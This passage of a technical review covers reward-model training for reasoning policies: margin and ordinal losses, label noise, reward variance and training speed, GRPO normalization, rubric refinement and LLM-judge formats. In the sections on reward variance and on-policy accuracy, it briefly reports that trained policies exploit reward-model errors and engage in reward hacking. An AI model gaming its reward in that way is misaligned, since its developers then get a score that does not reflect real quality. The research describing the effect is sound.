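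Both methods give the largest margins to pairs that the model already finds clear. In *APLOT*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead gave larger margins to pairs that look alike and have similar scores, arguing that the model needs more pressure to tell them apart. The method compares each preferred response in a training batch with every rejected response. It measures how similar the two are in the model's internal representations and how weakly the scores separate them, then averages the two measures into one number. An optimal transport calculation, which finds the way to match one set of items to another with the smallest total, combines these numbers into a margin of at most 1 for each pair.

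With a 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 training pairs, this raised accuracy on Chat-Hard from 37.3% to 42.5%, while a fixed margin of 1 reached 37.5%. All three are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model still judged close pairs poorly. The result was more useful for a strong public reward model with 8 billion parameters, whose accuracy on Chat-Hard rose from 87.3% to 89.0% after further training, though that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the margin from that of the extra training.

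Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, asked annotators which of two preferences was stronger. If A beats B by more than C beats D, the loss for the stronger pair is

−log σ((r_A − r_B) − (r_C − r_D))

The gap between C and D acts as the margin for A and B. Training treats that gap as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by putting C and D in the wrong order.

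The team tested the idea with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs and treats the change in a response's probability as its score. They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and derived the strength comparisons from existing ratings. One version, which compared every pair with two weaker ones, reached 80.0% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 71.2% for the plain loss. It did especially well on weak preferences.

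That looks like the largest gain on close pairs in this literature, but the margins may not have caused it. When the team replaced the strength labels with uninformative ones, accuracy rose slightly. They concluded that the gain may come mainly from the sampling, which shows the model more comparisons among weak preferences. The same version scored 59.6% on Chat-Hard, compared with 64.5% for the plain loss. A second version, which paired preferences at random, left accuracy on held-out pairs unchanged at 71.1%, but another reward model preferred responses from the policy trained with this version to those from the plain-loss baseline 62.4% of the time.

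### Estimating the thresholds

Ordinal regression is an older statistical method for ordered labels such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better". It assumes that the labels reflect a continuous quantity and estimates the thresholds that separate one label from the next. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) applied it to reward models, with the score gap as the continuous quantity.

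Write s for the gap. If a label covers the range from threshold a to threshold b, its probability is

P(label) = σ(b − s) − σ(a − s)

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Three strengths in each direction plus "about equal" make seven labels, with six thresholds between them. The most successful version forces the thresholds to be symmetrical around zero, so that "A is slightly better than B" means the same as "B is slightly worse than A". The thresholds and the reward model learn together.

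Suppose the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, so that "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5. For this label, the loss widens a gap of 0 with a gradient of magnitude 0.44, leaves a gap of 1 unchanged, and narrows a gap of 3 with a gradient of magnitude 0.74. A loss with a margin or a weight instead always widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The top label, "much better", has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log σ(s − 3). This is the *Llama 2* loss with a margin of 3, except that the margin is learned from the data.

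If the model already places every pair in the right range, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all scores and thresholds by the same factor, without limit. The team proved this and added a penalty on large thresholds to prevent it.

They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks, which gives twelve average scores. The symmetrical version had the best average in seven of the twelve, ahead of the margin, the weight and the other alternatives. On Chat-Hard it was best in four of six cases, but its advantage is hard to rely on because it varied with the base model, from 6.8 points above the best older remedy to 9.7 points below it. The models learned little about mathematics with any of the losses. Their accuracy on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, the second benchmark, ranged from 50% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%.

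The clearest benefit is in predicting strength. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Models trained with the older losses, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%.

They also report that the average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell by 87% compared with the plain loss, from 3.83 to 0.50. Some of this drop may be a change of scale, because the penalty on thresholds keeps all scores small. Dividing every score by ten would cut the average gap by 90% without correcting any pairs. The number of wrongly ranked pairs is better evidence, and it fell from 433 to 282.

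### Distributions and soft targets

Other methods change what the model predicts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026) trains a model to give each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, using the language model's probabilities for those digits. Training maximizes the probability that the preferred response wins, meaning that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other response's. A response's reward is its average rating under that distribution.

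A distribution over scores can represent uncertainty that a single score can't. If one response certainly deserves a 7 and another a 6, the first always wins. If the first is equally likely to deserve a 5 or a 9, its average is still 7, but it wins only half the time. One weakness of the formula is that it counts ties as losses. When both responses are equally likely to deserve a 6 or a 7, it gives the preferred one only a 25% chance of winning, so training pushes the scores of even equally good responses apart.

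Replacing this loss with Bradley–Terry in the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. The paper also tests an addition in which annotators label responses as good, normal or bad, and training concentrates the ratings in the matching third of the scale. This raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 73.2% to 76.8%. Removing the part of the method that keeps widening gaps between those thirds lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.9 points. The largest drops were on responses that differed only marginally, though the paper gives no separate figure for these. In a role-play test with mixed training data, the plain loss ranked 73.8% of pairs correctly, the distribution 74.4% and a simple margin 75.3%. Adding the quality labels raised the distribution to 75.8%.

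A simpler option keeps the single score but changes the target to soft labels. These assign a probability to each strength of preference, for example 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, instead of treating every verdict as certain. The loss is lowest at score gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, respectively. Once a pair reaches its target gap, further training on that pair doesn't widen it. In Afsharrad and colleagues' experiments, soft labels had the best average in only one of the twelve comparisons, perhaps because someone still has to choose the probabilities.

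In *MEDCOAST*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) used soft targets for reasoning without human strength labels. They sampled chains of reasoning on medical questions and grouped similar steps into a tree. Each point in the tree represents a prefix, the reasoning up to that step. A prefix's quality score, between 0 and 1, can combine the share of its continuations that reach a correct answer with how far along the prefix is towards the nearest correct answer. The model then compares sibling prefixes, which share every step but the last. The target for a pair is σ(q₁ − q₂), where q is the quality score, so the loss is lowest when the model's score gap equals the quality gap. If continuations succeed 80% of the time from one prefix and 30% from its sibling, and the quality score uses only this success rate, the target gap is 0.5 and a larger gap raises the loss.

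This matches the aim of learning how much better one piece of reasoning is than another, but training the model to compare siblings gave only slightly better final answers than training it to predict each quality score directly. The reward model has only 149 million parameters. The team used its scores to guide a search for answers at test time, not to train a policy, and did not report accuracy on close pairs.

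### When a margin amplifies label noise

Close pairs have the least reliable labels, so it matters how each loss responds to mistakes. Suppose the better trace wins 60% of the verdicts across many similar comparisons. The plain loss is minimized at a score gap of 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% preference. With a margin of 3 in favor of whichever trace won each verdict, the loss is minimized at a gap of about 2.3, which corresponds to a 91% preference. The model still ranks the traces correctly, but it is overconfident about a close pair.

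The ranking can also suffer if the model is flexible enough to memorize individual labels. Once the model has fitted a wrong label with a score gap of 1, the gradient that widens this mistaken gap has a magnitude of 0.27 under the plain loss and 0.88 with a margin of 3.

A margin also has an effect in the other direction, giving the correctly labelled majority relatively more influence over mislabelled pairs. Suppose the model correctly separates two kinds of response by a gap of 1. Under the plain loss, the gradient on the score gap has magnitude 0.73 for a mislabelled pair and 0.27 for a correctly labelled one, so each mistake counts nearly three times as much as a correct label. With a margin of 1, the magnitudes are 0.88 and 0.50, so each mistake counts less than twice as much.

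This may explain a result from Li and colleagues, who added 20% label noise to 20,000 training pairs. Average accuracy on three test sets was 72.4% with the plain loss, 74.0% with a fixed margin and 76.2% with their adaptive margin, though the fixed margin did worse than the plain loss on one set. So a margin does not always worsen the effects of label noise, at least when the errors are random and most labels are right. But accuracy measures only the order of the scores, so it would not detect the inflated gaps.

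The main danger is setting a large margin on pairs whose labels are nearly random. The *Llama 2* scheme avoids this as long as annotators judge preference strength well, because the closest pairs get no margin. A fixed margin doesn't avoid it, and a margin that grows with similarity is largest for the pairs whose labels are most likely to be wrong.

Ordinal regression tolerates small labeling errors better than random labels. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label up or down by one level, average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 84.3% to 84.6%. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered it to 80.4%, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. With half the labels random, accuracy fell by 9.2 points on Chat-Hard, which has closer pairs, and by 4.7 points on the ordinary Chat category. The team did not repeat the test with a margin or a weight, so the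 results don't show which loss is most robust to noise.

Filtering out doubtful pairs reduces noise, but it also removes examples that could teach a model that some score gaps should be small. Wang and colleagues excluded the 22% of pairs whose average preference was zero and trained on 6,766. Ordinal regression can use such pairs because "about equal" is one of its labels, and Afsharrad and colleagues had 8,677 training pairs from the same dataset. For groups of similar traces from one policy, a label that teaches the model to keep two scores close may be as useful as one that teaches it to separate them.

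## Why the spread of scores affects learning

Two equally good traces should get nearly equal scores. But if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything a policy writes, the policy learns slowly, even when the model ranks every pair correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved this for training that uses the scores without rescaling them, and tested it on chat responses. Only part of the result applies to GRPO, because GRPO rescales the scores in every group.

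### Reward variance

The usual measure of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs it puts in the right order. Razin and colleagues studied a second quantity, *reward variance*. This is the variance of the model's scores over the outputs that the current policy is likely to write for a prompt:

Var(r) = E[(r − r̄)²] = ½ E[(r₁ − r₂)²]

Here E is the average over outputs sampled from the policy, r̄ is the average score, and r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two outputs sampled independently. The second form holds because the difference between two independent scores averages zero and has twice the variance of a single score. Reward variance is therefore half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt.

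Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four traces. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and another scores them 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. Both models rank the traces identically, but the variance of the scores is 0.1125 for the first model and 0.000125 for the second, which is 900 times smaller.

Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model might score an elegant proof very highly, but if the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing it, the score adds almost nothing to the variance.

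### A lower bound on training time

The main theorem concerns the time t that training takes to raise the policy's expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount:

t ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average covers the training prompts and uses the initial policy. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. An eightfold drop in variance doubles the bound, and a thousandfold drop multiplies it by ten. In the four-trace example, compressing the scores multiplies the bound by 9.7.

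The reason is that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, nearly vanishes when the scores are close together. Without a KL penalty, it equals

E[(r − r̄) ∇log π(y)]

where ∇log π(y) is the change in the policy's parameters that would most increase the probability of output y. If every likely output scores close to the average, every factor (r − r̄) is close to zero, and so is the gradient. Only differences from the average count, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to one and training can't make them all more likely at once.

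The power of 1/3 comes from splitting the outputs into those that score within some distance c of the average and those that score further away. The near ones contribute at most an amount proportional to c to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the far ones have a total probability of at most Var/c², so their contribution is at most proportional to Var/c². These two limits balance when c is about Var^(1/3), so the gradient can't exceed a constant times Var^(1/3).

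The proof shows that a tiny initial gradient cannot grow quickly enough to do little harm, because the variance grows at a rate of at most a constant times Var^(4/3). A low variance therefore stays low for a time proportional to Var^(−1/3), which gives the theorem.

The exact exponent deserves little weight, because the same paper derives a different one, −1/2, for a simplified policy with one adjustable number per possible output. Under that exponent, an eightfold drop in variance multiplies the bound by 2.8. The constant C also shrinks with the square of the maximum output length, so the bound is much weaker for traces of thousands of tokens than for short replies. Because it is a lower bound, it shows that low variance makes training slow, but not that high variance makes it fast. The analysis also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates each gradient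 from a few samples.

### Perfect ranking, slow training

A perfectly accurate reward model can still have arbitrarily low variance, so it can make training arbitrarily slow. Razin and colleagues also proved that, for the simplified kind of policy, training with an almost completely inaccurate model can be much faster. In their example, the reward model gives one good output a high score and ranks nearly all the others wrongly. Training quickly makes the good output more likely, and the mistakes hardly matter because the other scores are all low.

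At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training, so the result doesn't mean that accurate models are worse. It also doesn't apply when a reward model only selects the best of several finished outputs, as the Thinking Reward Model did with sixteen traces per competition problem. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfect ranking is always optimal for it.

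The team needed to know the true quality of every response in the experiments, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 2023, fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Five of the reward models differed in their training data. The share of prompts whose training pairs were *on-policy*, meaning written by the policy itself, ranged from 0% to 100%. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept the ranking perfect but nearly erased the separation between scores on those prompts.

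| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The training rule was RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which subtracts the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt from each output's reward and does not rescale the result. With the two outputs per prompt used here, each output's advantage is its own score minus the other's. The average square of this difference is twice the reward variance, so low variance means small updates.

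The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.834 with improvement in true reward after one epoch of training. Accuracy correlated negatively, at −0.283 when measured on the policy's outputs and −0.507 on UltraFeedback, partly because the set included a perfectly accurate model built to raise the true reward slowly. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.940.

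Some of the imperfect reward models even outperformed the ground truth in the first couple of epochs. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell, because the policy had begun to exploit their errors. With accurate models, the policy also moved less far from its starting point for the same true improvement.

The correlation of 0.834 was the highest of several. In three variations with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, variance had correlations of 0.409, 0.259 and 0.391 with true improvement. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly in each, at 0.892, 0.286 and 0.732. All these figures are rough because each experiment used only six reward models, but they indicate that variance alone is a weak guide to how much a policy will truly improve.

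The comparison also depends on how the team put the reward models on a common scale. They divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across all 5,000 outputs for 500 prompts. A variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the variation was between outputs for the same prompt and the rest was between prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves the average score for each prompt arbitrary, so part of the variation between prompts may be meaningless. When the team repeated one of the smaller experiments with scores scaled to give every reward model the same average variance, the correlation between the original variance figures and true improvement fell from 0.409 to 0.279.

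### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

The table also shows that a reward model's accuracy depends on whose outputs it ranks. As the share of on-policy training pairs fell from 100% to 0%, accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 63.0% to 76.2%, but accuracy on the policy's outputs fell from 66.0% to 58.7%. A developer who looked only at UltraFeedback accuracy would have picked the model that was worst at ranking the policy's outputs. Razin and colleagues found that models like this one trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

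Public benchmarks measure off-policy accuracy, because their responses come from a fixed set of models. The Thinking Reward Model's 88.6% is also off-policy, since it was measured on traces from seven open models. The reward model might rank a new policy's traces less accurately. The policy also changes during training, so even an on-policy figure becomes outdated.

In another experiment, the team trained six policies with four public reward models. The results for one of them, RM-Gemma-2B, show that high variance is not enough without accuracy. It had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most during training. But it ranked only 64% to 68% of on-policy pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the other three, and it produced the smallest true improvement for four of the six policies.

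No reward model was best for every policy. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that the team had fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised the true reward the most, by 0.320, while the others raised it by 0.274 to 0.280. For Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised it the least, by 0.097, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B the most, by 0.124. Choosing between these two reward models by their RewardBench scores would have meant using GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) rather than RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) for both policies.

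In an extreme case from the theory, two answers are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to answer A and another only to answer B. A policy that often writes A and almost never writes B learns quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. In reasoning tasks, learning could be this slow when a reward model favors a style of proof that the policy doesn't yet use.

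### What GRPO's division cancels

Multiplying every score by the same constant raises the variance, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it didn't change their results. Training estimates the gradient from a few samples, and the constant amplifies the signal and the sampling noise equally.

Stretching the scores has no effect under GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. In the four-trace example, the wide and compressed scores both give advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The compressed version of ArmoRM would therefore work about as well as the original under GRPO. The cancellation fails only when the gaps between scores are very small, because implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If a group's standard deviation equals that constant, its advantages are half the usual size.

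The team repeated the experiment with public reward models using GRPO, though not the one with the compressed model. The results for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy were:

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | True gain, RLOO | True gain, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.176 | 0.131 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.148 | 0.067 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.173 | 0.101 |
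| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.108 | 0.080 |

Under GRPO, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest true gain. For the two Llama policies, the gains were too close to separate the reward models clearly, ranging from 0.274 to 0.290 for one policy and from 0.139 to 0.159 for the other. These results give no evidence that higher variance helped.

These runs are an extreme test because they also used only two outputs per prompt. With two outputs, GRPO gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between their scores (leaving aside the KL penalty), so the policy is trained only on which output scored higher.

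In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter again, and a single outlier can greatly shrink the differences between the other traces' advantages. Suppose seven sound traces score from 1.0 to 1.6 in steps of 0.1, and an eighth, which breaks off partway, scores −10. The seven get advantages between +0.30 and +0.46, so training reinforces them almost equally. Without the eighth trace, their advantages would run from −1.5 to +1.5. The group of eight has a very high variance, but most of it comes from the gap between the broken trace and the rest.

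### Noise in groups with little spread

Since GRPO enlarges even tiny gaps, it matters whether they are real. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this by writing each score as true quality plus random noise. If f is the true quality and τ² is the variance of the noise, the variance of the scores is about Var(f) + τ², and the share that reflects real differences is

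Var(f) / (Var(f) + τ²)

Suppose a reward model's scores contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true qualities of the trajectories in a group have a standard deviation of 0.3, 90% of the variance in scores comes from real differences in quality. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05, only 20% does. GRPO divides the advantages in each group by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the policy changes as much in response to the second group, which is mostly noise, as to the first. Without this division, the advantages in the second group would be about a third as large as those in the first.

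The paper tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and a learned reward model on open-ended chat prompts. Removing the division raised the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares responses, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On a creative-writing test, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. Removing the division made little difference on mathematics with rewards of 1 and 0.

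Rewards of 1 and 0 are safer because they limit how much dividing by the standard deviation can change one group's weight relative to another's. In a group of eight with mixed outcomes, the standard deviation always lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so the relative weight can change by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves this and shows that finer-grained rewards have no such limit. One reward it tested, on a task of recommending items, was the share of people who had named the recommended item. If only one recommendation in a group was named by anyone, and by just one person out of 40, it gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named it.

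In one run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training with this fractional reward broke down after about 850 steps, and the policy's divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. But after the team added a control on length, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained normally with the same reward, and dividing by each group's standard deviation improved its results. The amplification of a single vote is therefore a worst case. A scorer of reasoning traces also gives fractional rewards, and the spread of its scores can fall below 0.33 in a group where every answer is correct.

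As Bay and Yearick describe, the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives two reasons for keeping the division: it evens out the size of the advantages across prompts and makes training more stable. *Many Right Answers* also tried dividing by the standard deviation over the whole batch. This keeps the overall size of the updates steady while letting groups with larger gaps between scores count for more, and the fractional reward kept improving with it.

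Jiao, Lv and colleagues (2026) propose a different remedy in *Smooth Operator*. They keep the division but multiply each advantage by a measure of the answer's absolute accuracy. They trained vision-language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to estimate depths and distances in images, where a program can measure the error. If the best answer in a poor group has an accuracy of 0.1, its advantage shrinks to a tenth or less. The worst answers also get advantages near zero, so training barely discourages them. The method needs scores with a fixed meaning, which a Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't provide.

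### Choosing problems by their variance

A trainer can also skip groups with little spread instead of changing the formula. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted training prompts into six equal sets by reward variance and measured the gradient from each. The part of the gradient that came from the reward grew steadily with variance, while the part from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output was the same in every set. Training on low-variance prompts therefore mostly pulled the policy towards general behaviour that had little to do with the prompt.

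They link this to a failure they call *template collapse*, in which a model's reasoning looks varied for any one problem but is much the same across problems. Their remedy ranks the prompts in each batch by score variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. This improved results on planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming.

The same measurements showed that the reward still produced sizeable gradients on prompts with almost no variance in scores, although those gradients carried hardly any useful information. GRPO's formula makes this likely because the squared advantages in a group of eight always add up to eight, however small the gaps between scores, unless all the scores are tied. Random differences between the traces therefore push the policy about equally hard in every group without a complete tie, even though the useful part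 of the update can shrink.

In *MMR1*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose problems in a similar way for models that reason about images. They favored problems that the policy solves about half the time and problems on which its attempts differ most in wording. In their theorem, the expected gain from one update is at least proportional to the reward variance, which would complement the upper limit on speed from Razin and colleagues. However, they assume that the squared gradient is at least proportional to the variance, and the result follows mostly from that assumption.

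Filtering problems by score variance suits a verifier better than a learned scorer. High variance from a verifier means that some attempts succeeded and others failed. A learned scorer can also produce high variance because its scores are erratic on that problem, in which case the filter would select for noise. Scoring a few traces twice with a judge, or with two separately trained reward models, would help to tell these cases apart.

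### Accuracy among the best outputs

Even when the gaps between scores are reliable, they can be in the wrong part of the quality range. A reward model might clearly separate nonsense from competent work but fail to distinguish competent work from excellent work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that mistakes among the best outputs do by far the most damage.

Their theory starts from the policy that training would reach if it perfectly balanced the reward against a KL penalty of weight β:

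π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀ is the starting policy. Each output's original probability grows by a factor that is exponential in its score, so high-scoring outputs soon dominate. To isolate the effect of ranking mistakes, the theory expresses both true quality and the reward model's score as positions between 0 and 1 among the starting policy's outputs. A mistake then means that outputs have swapped places. Under this assumption, every reward model moves the policy equally far from its starting point, and the average true quality of the trained policy is

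∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

where q(u) is the true position of the output that the reward model places at u, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. With β = 0.1, an output at the very top counts 148 times as much as one in the middle. The formula gives these results:

| Mistake in the ranking | Average true position after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 0.898 |
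| Top half in reverse order | 0.595 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 0.890 |

Reversing the bottom half of the ranking barely lowers the result, while reversing the top half removes most of the improvement over the starting average of 0.5. Reversing only the top tenth has little effect at this penalty strength, because even the output wrongly ranked first is better than 90% of what the starting policy writes. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.02, the same mistake lowers the result from 0.980 to 0.919. Errors at the very top therefore matter most when training moves the policy far from its starting point.

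This fits with the findings on reward variance. Variance among the outputs that the policy already writes at the start of training affects how fast training begins. How good the policy can become depends partly on the reward model's accuracy among the best outputs, which the policy will write later.

A policy rarely produces its best possible outputs, so they are scarce in on-policy training data. Stronger models can supply good examples, but a reward model trained on these may learn to recognize the stronger model's style. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 such responses to a Bradley–Terry model's training data didn't help the model guide the policy. They instead used *rubrics*, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

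Rubrics often give two good responses the same score, so the team refined the rubrics over repeated rounds. In each round, they scored a pool of responses with the current rubric, took the top two, and had GPT-4.1 identify what distinguished them and add or sharpen a criterion to capture the difference. In one medical example, two strong responses tied until a new criterion required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them mentioned.

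The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, with rubrics refined on different pairs of responses. The "good" pair came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pair from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pairs from several strong models. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model of the same size, as judged by GPT-4.1. The accuracy columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of stronger and weaker responses.

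| Rubric | Accuracy, stronger responses | Accuracy, weaker responses | Win rate, general | Win rate, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% |

The best evidence for the theory comes from comparing one good pair with one great pair. The great pair made the rubric more accurate on strong responses and slightly less accurate on weak ones, and the policy trained with that rubric did better on both sets of prompts. The last two rows support the theory less well, because the diverse pairs gave the best policy but not the highest accuracy on strong responses. The team counted ties as errors, so accuracy below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than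 guessing. Some of the gain probably came from breaking ties, which also gives GRPO a difference to learn from.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the policy may have partly learned that model's preferences. The team chose this setup to remove any mismatch between the source of the rubrics and the final judge. On HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts, the score also rose, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. Fine-tuning the policy on responses from the stronger model also gave 0.300.

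These tasks had no single answer that a program could check, so results on them don't show how much the method would help with mathematical reasoning. The Thinking Reward Model, which learned only from correct traces, followed a similar principle. But the filter on its training data removed closely matched pairs, the kind that improved the rubrics in *Chasing the Tail*.

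## Getting a ranking from a judge

To train a policy with a judge, developers have to choose how many traces it reads at once and how to turn its written verdicts into rewards. There are three basic formats:

| The judge reads | The judge returns | Calls for eight traces | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace (*pointwise*) | A score | 8 | The standard drifts between calls; scores tie |
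| Two traces (*pairwise*) | A preference, or a score for each | 28 for all pairs | The order of the traces sways the verdict; verdicts contradict each other |
| The whole group (*listwise*) | A ranking or a list of scores | 1 | The input becomes very long; each score depends on the other traces |

### One trace at a time

A pointwise judge reads the problem and a single trace, writes a critique and ends with a score, for example from 1 to 10. It never sees the other traces, so it can't check that it is applying the same standard to all of them. Scoring every trace in the group two points too high does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. But if the judge is stricter in one call than in another, the weaker of two traces can get the higher score.

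Coarse scores also produce ties between responses. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a tie rate of 8.2% across its test sets. Averaging two scores per response lowered the rate to 2.3%, and averaging eight lowered it to 0.47%. Averaging eight scores also raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter judge from 77.2% to 81.4%.

One method trains a pointwise judge from ordinary preference pairs. The judge scores each response four times. It earns a reward for each score of the preferred response that is above the rejected response's average, and for each score of the rejected response that is below the preferred response's average. This judge averaged 77.1% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two sets of test pairs. With the same base model and data, a pairwise judge averaged 77.7% and a scalar Bradley–Terry model 71.6%. The pairwise judge did better than the pointwise one on RM-Bench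 (84.3% to 79.6%) but worse on JudgeBench (71.1% to 74.6%), so neither format was clearly better.

The pointwise judge needed 8 calls for a group of eight responses, while an earlier pairwise system that compared each response with four others needed 32. Judging took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for another pairwise judge. Training the pointwise judge took 22 extra hours, but the reinforcement learning then took 61 fewer hours.

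Pointwise judging has also worked for mathematics. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to label a policy's solutions as correct or incorrect without seeing the right answer. With this judge as the reward, Qwen3-1.7B's average on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%, compared with 36.1% for the best of three scalar reward models. However, the judge learned to predict correctness, so the result doesn't show that it could rank several correct traces.

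### Two traces at a time

A pairwise judge applies one standard to both traces because it reads them in the same call. Its best-known weakness is order bias, which means favoring a trace for its position. For example, a judge might pick the first of two equally good traces 60% of the time. Judging each pair in both orders cancels the bias on average but doubles the number of calls, from 28 to 56 when comparing every pair of eight traces. Randomizing the order requires no extra calls, but it only turns the bias into noise.

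In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to write responses and to judge its own responses in pairs, four times per pair and twice in each order. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without swapping the order, the judge came to favor whichever response was second, and the win rate reached only 54.0%. The bias could grow in this experiment because the judge was training too, whereas a frozen judge would keep the same bias throughout.

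### The whole group at once

Listwise judging needs only one call, but every trace has to fit in it. At the average trace length reached in the *SCOPE-RL* experiment, a group of eight would take up about 55,000 tokens. Pointwise judging would process the same total over eight calls, with one trace per call. Comparing every pair once would mean processing each trace seven times, or about 388,000 tokens in total.

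Order bias is also harder to remove with more traces, since two traces have two possible orders and eight have 40,320. Song and colleagues point out that the scores can shift when the set of candidates changes, which affects GRPO if the gaps between their scores change too.

Aggarwal and colleagues compared several formats, with at most three responses per call. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 chat prompts, using an untrained copy of the same model as the judge. When the judge compared responses, it scored each one, and a response's reward was its average score over all its comparisons. They also tried a *pivot* scheme that uses less compute, which picks one response at random and compares each of the others with it in both orders.

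| Judging scheme | Calls for eight responses | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| One at a time | 8 | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Pivot | 14 | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| All sets of three | 56 | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

(The paper lists 28 calls for all pairs, which leaves out the second order.)

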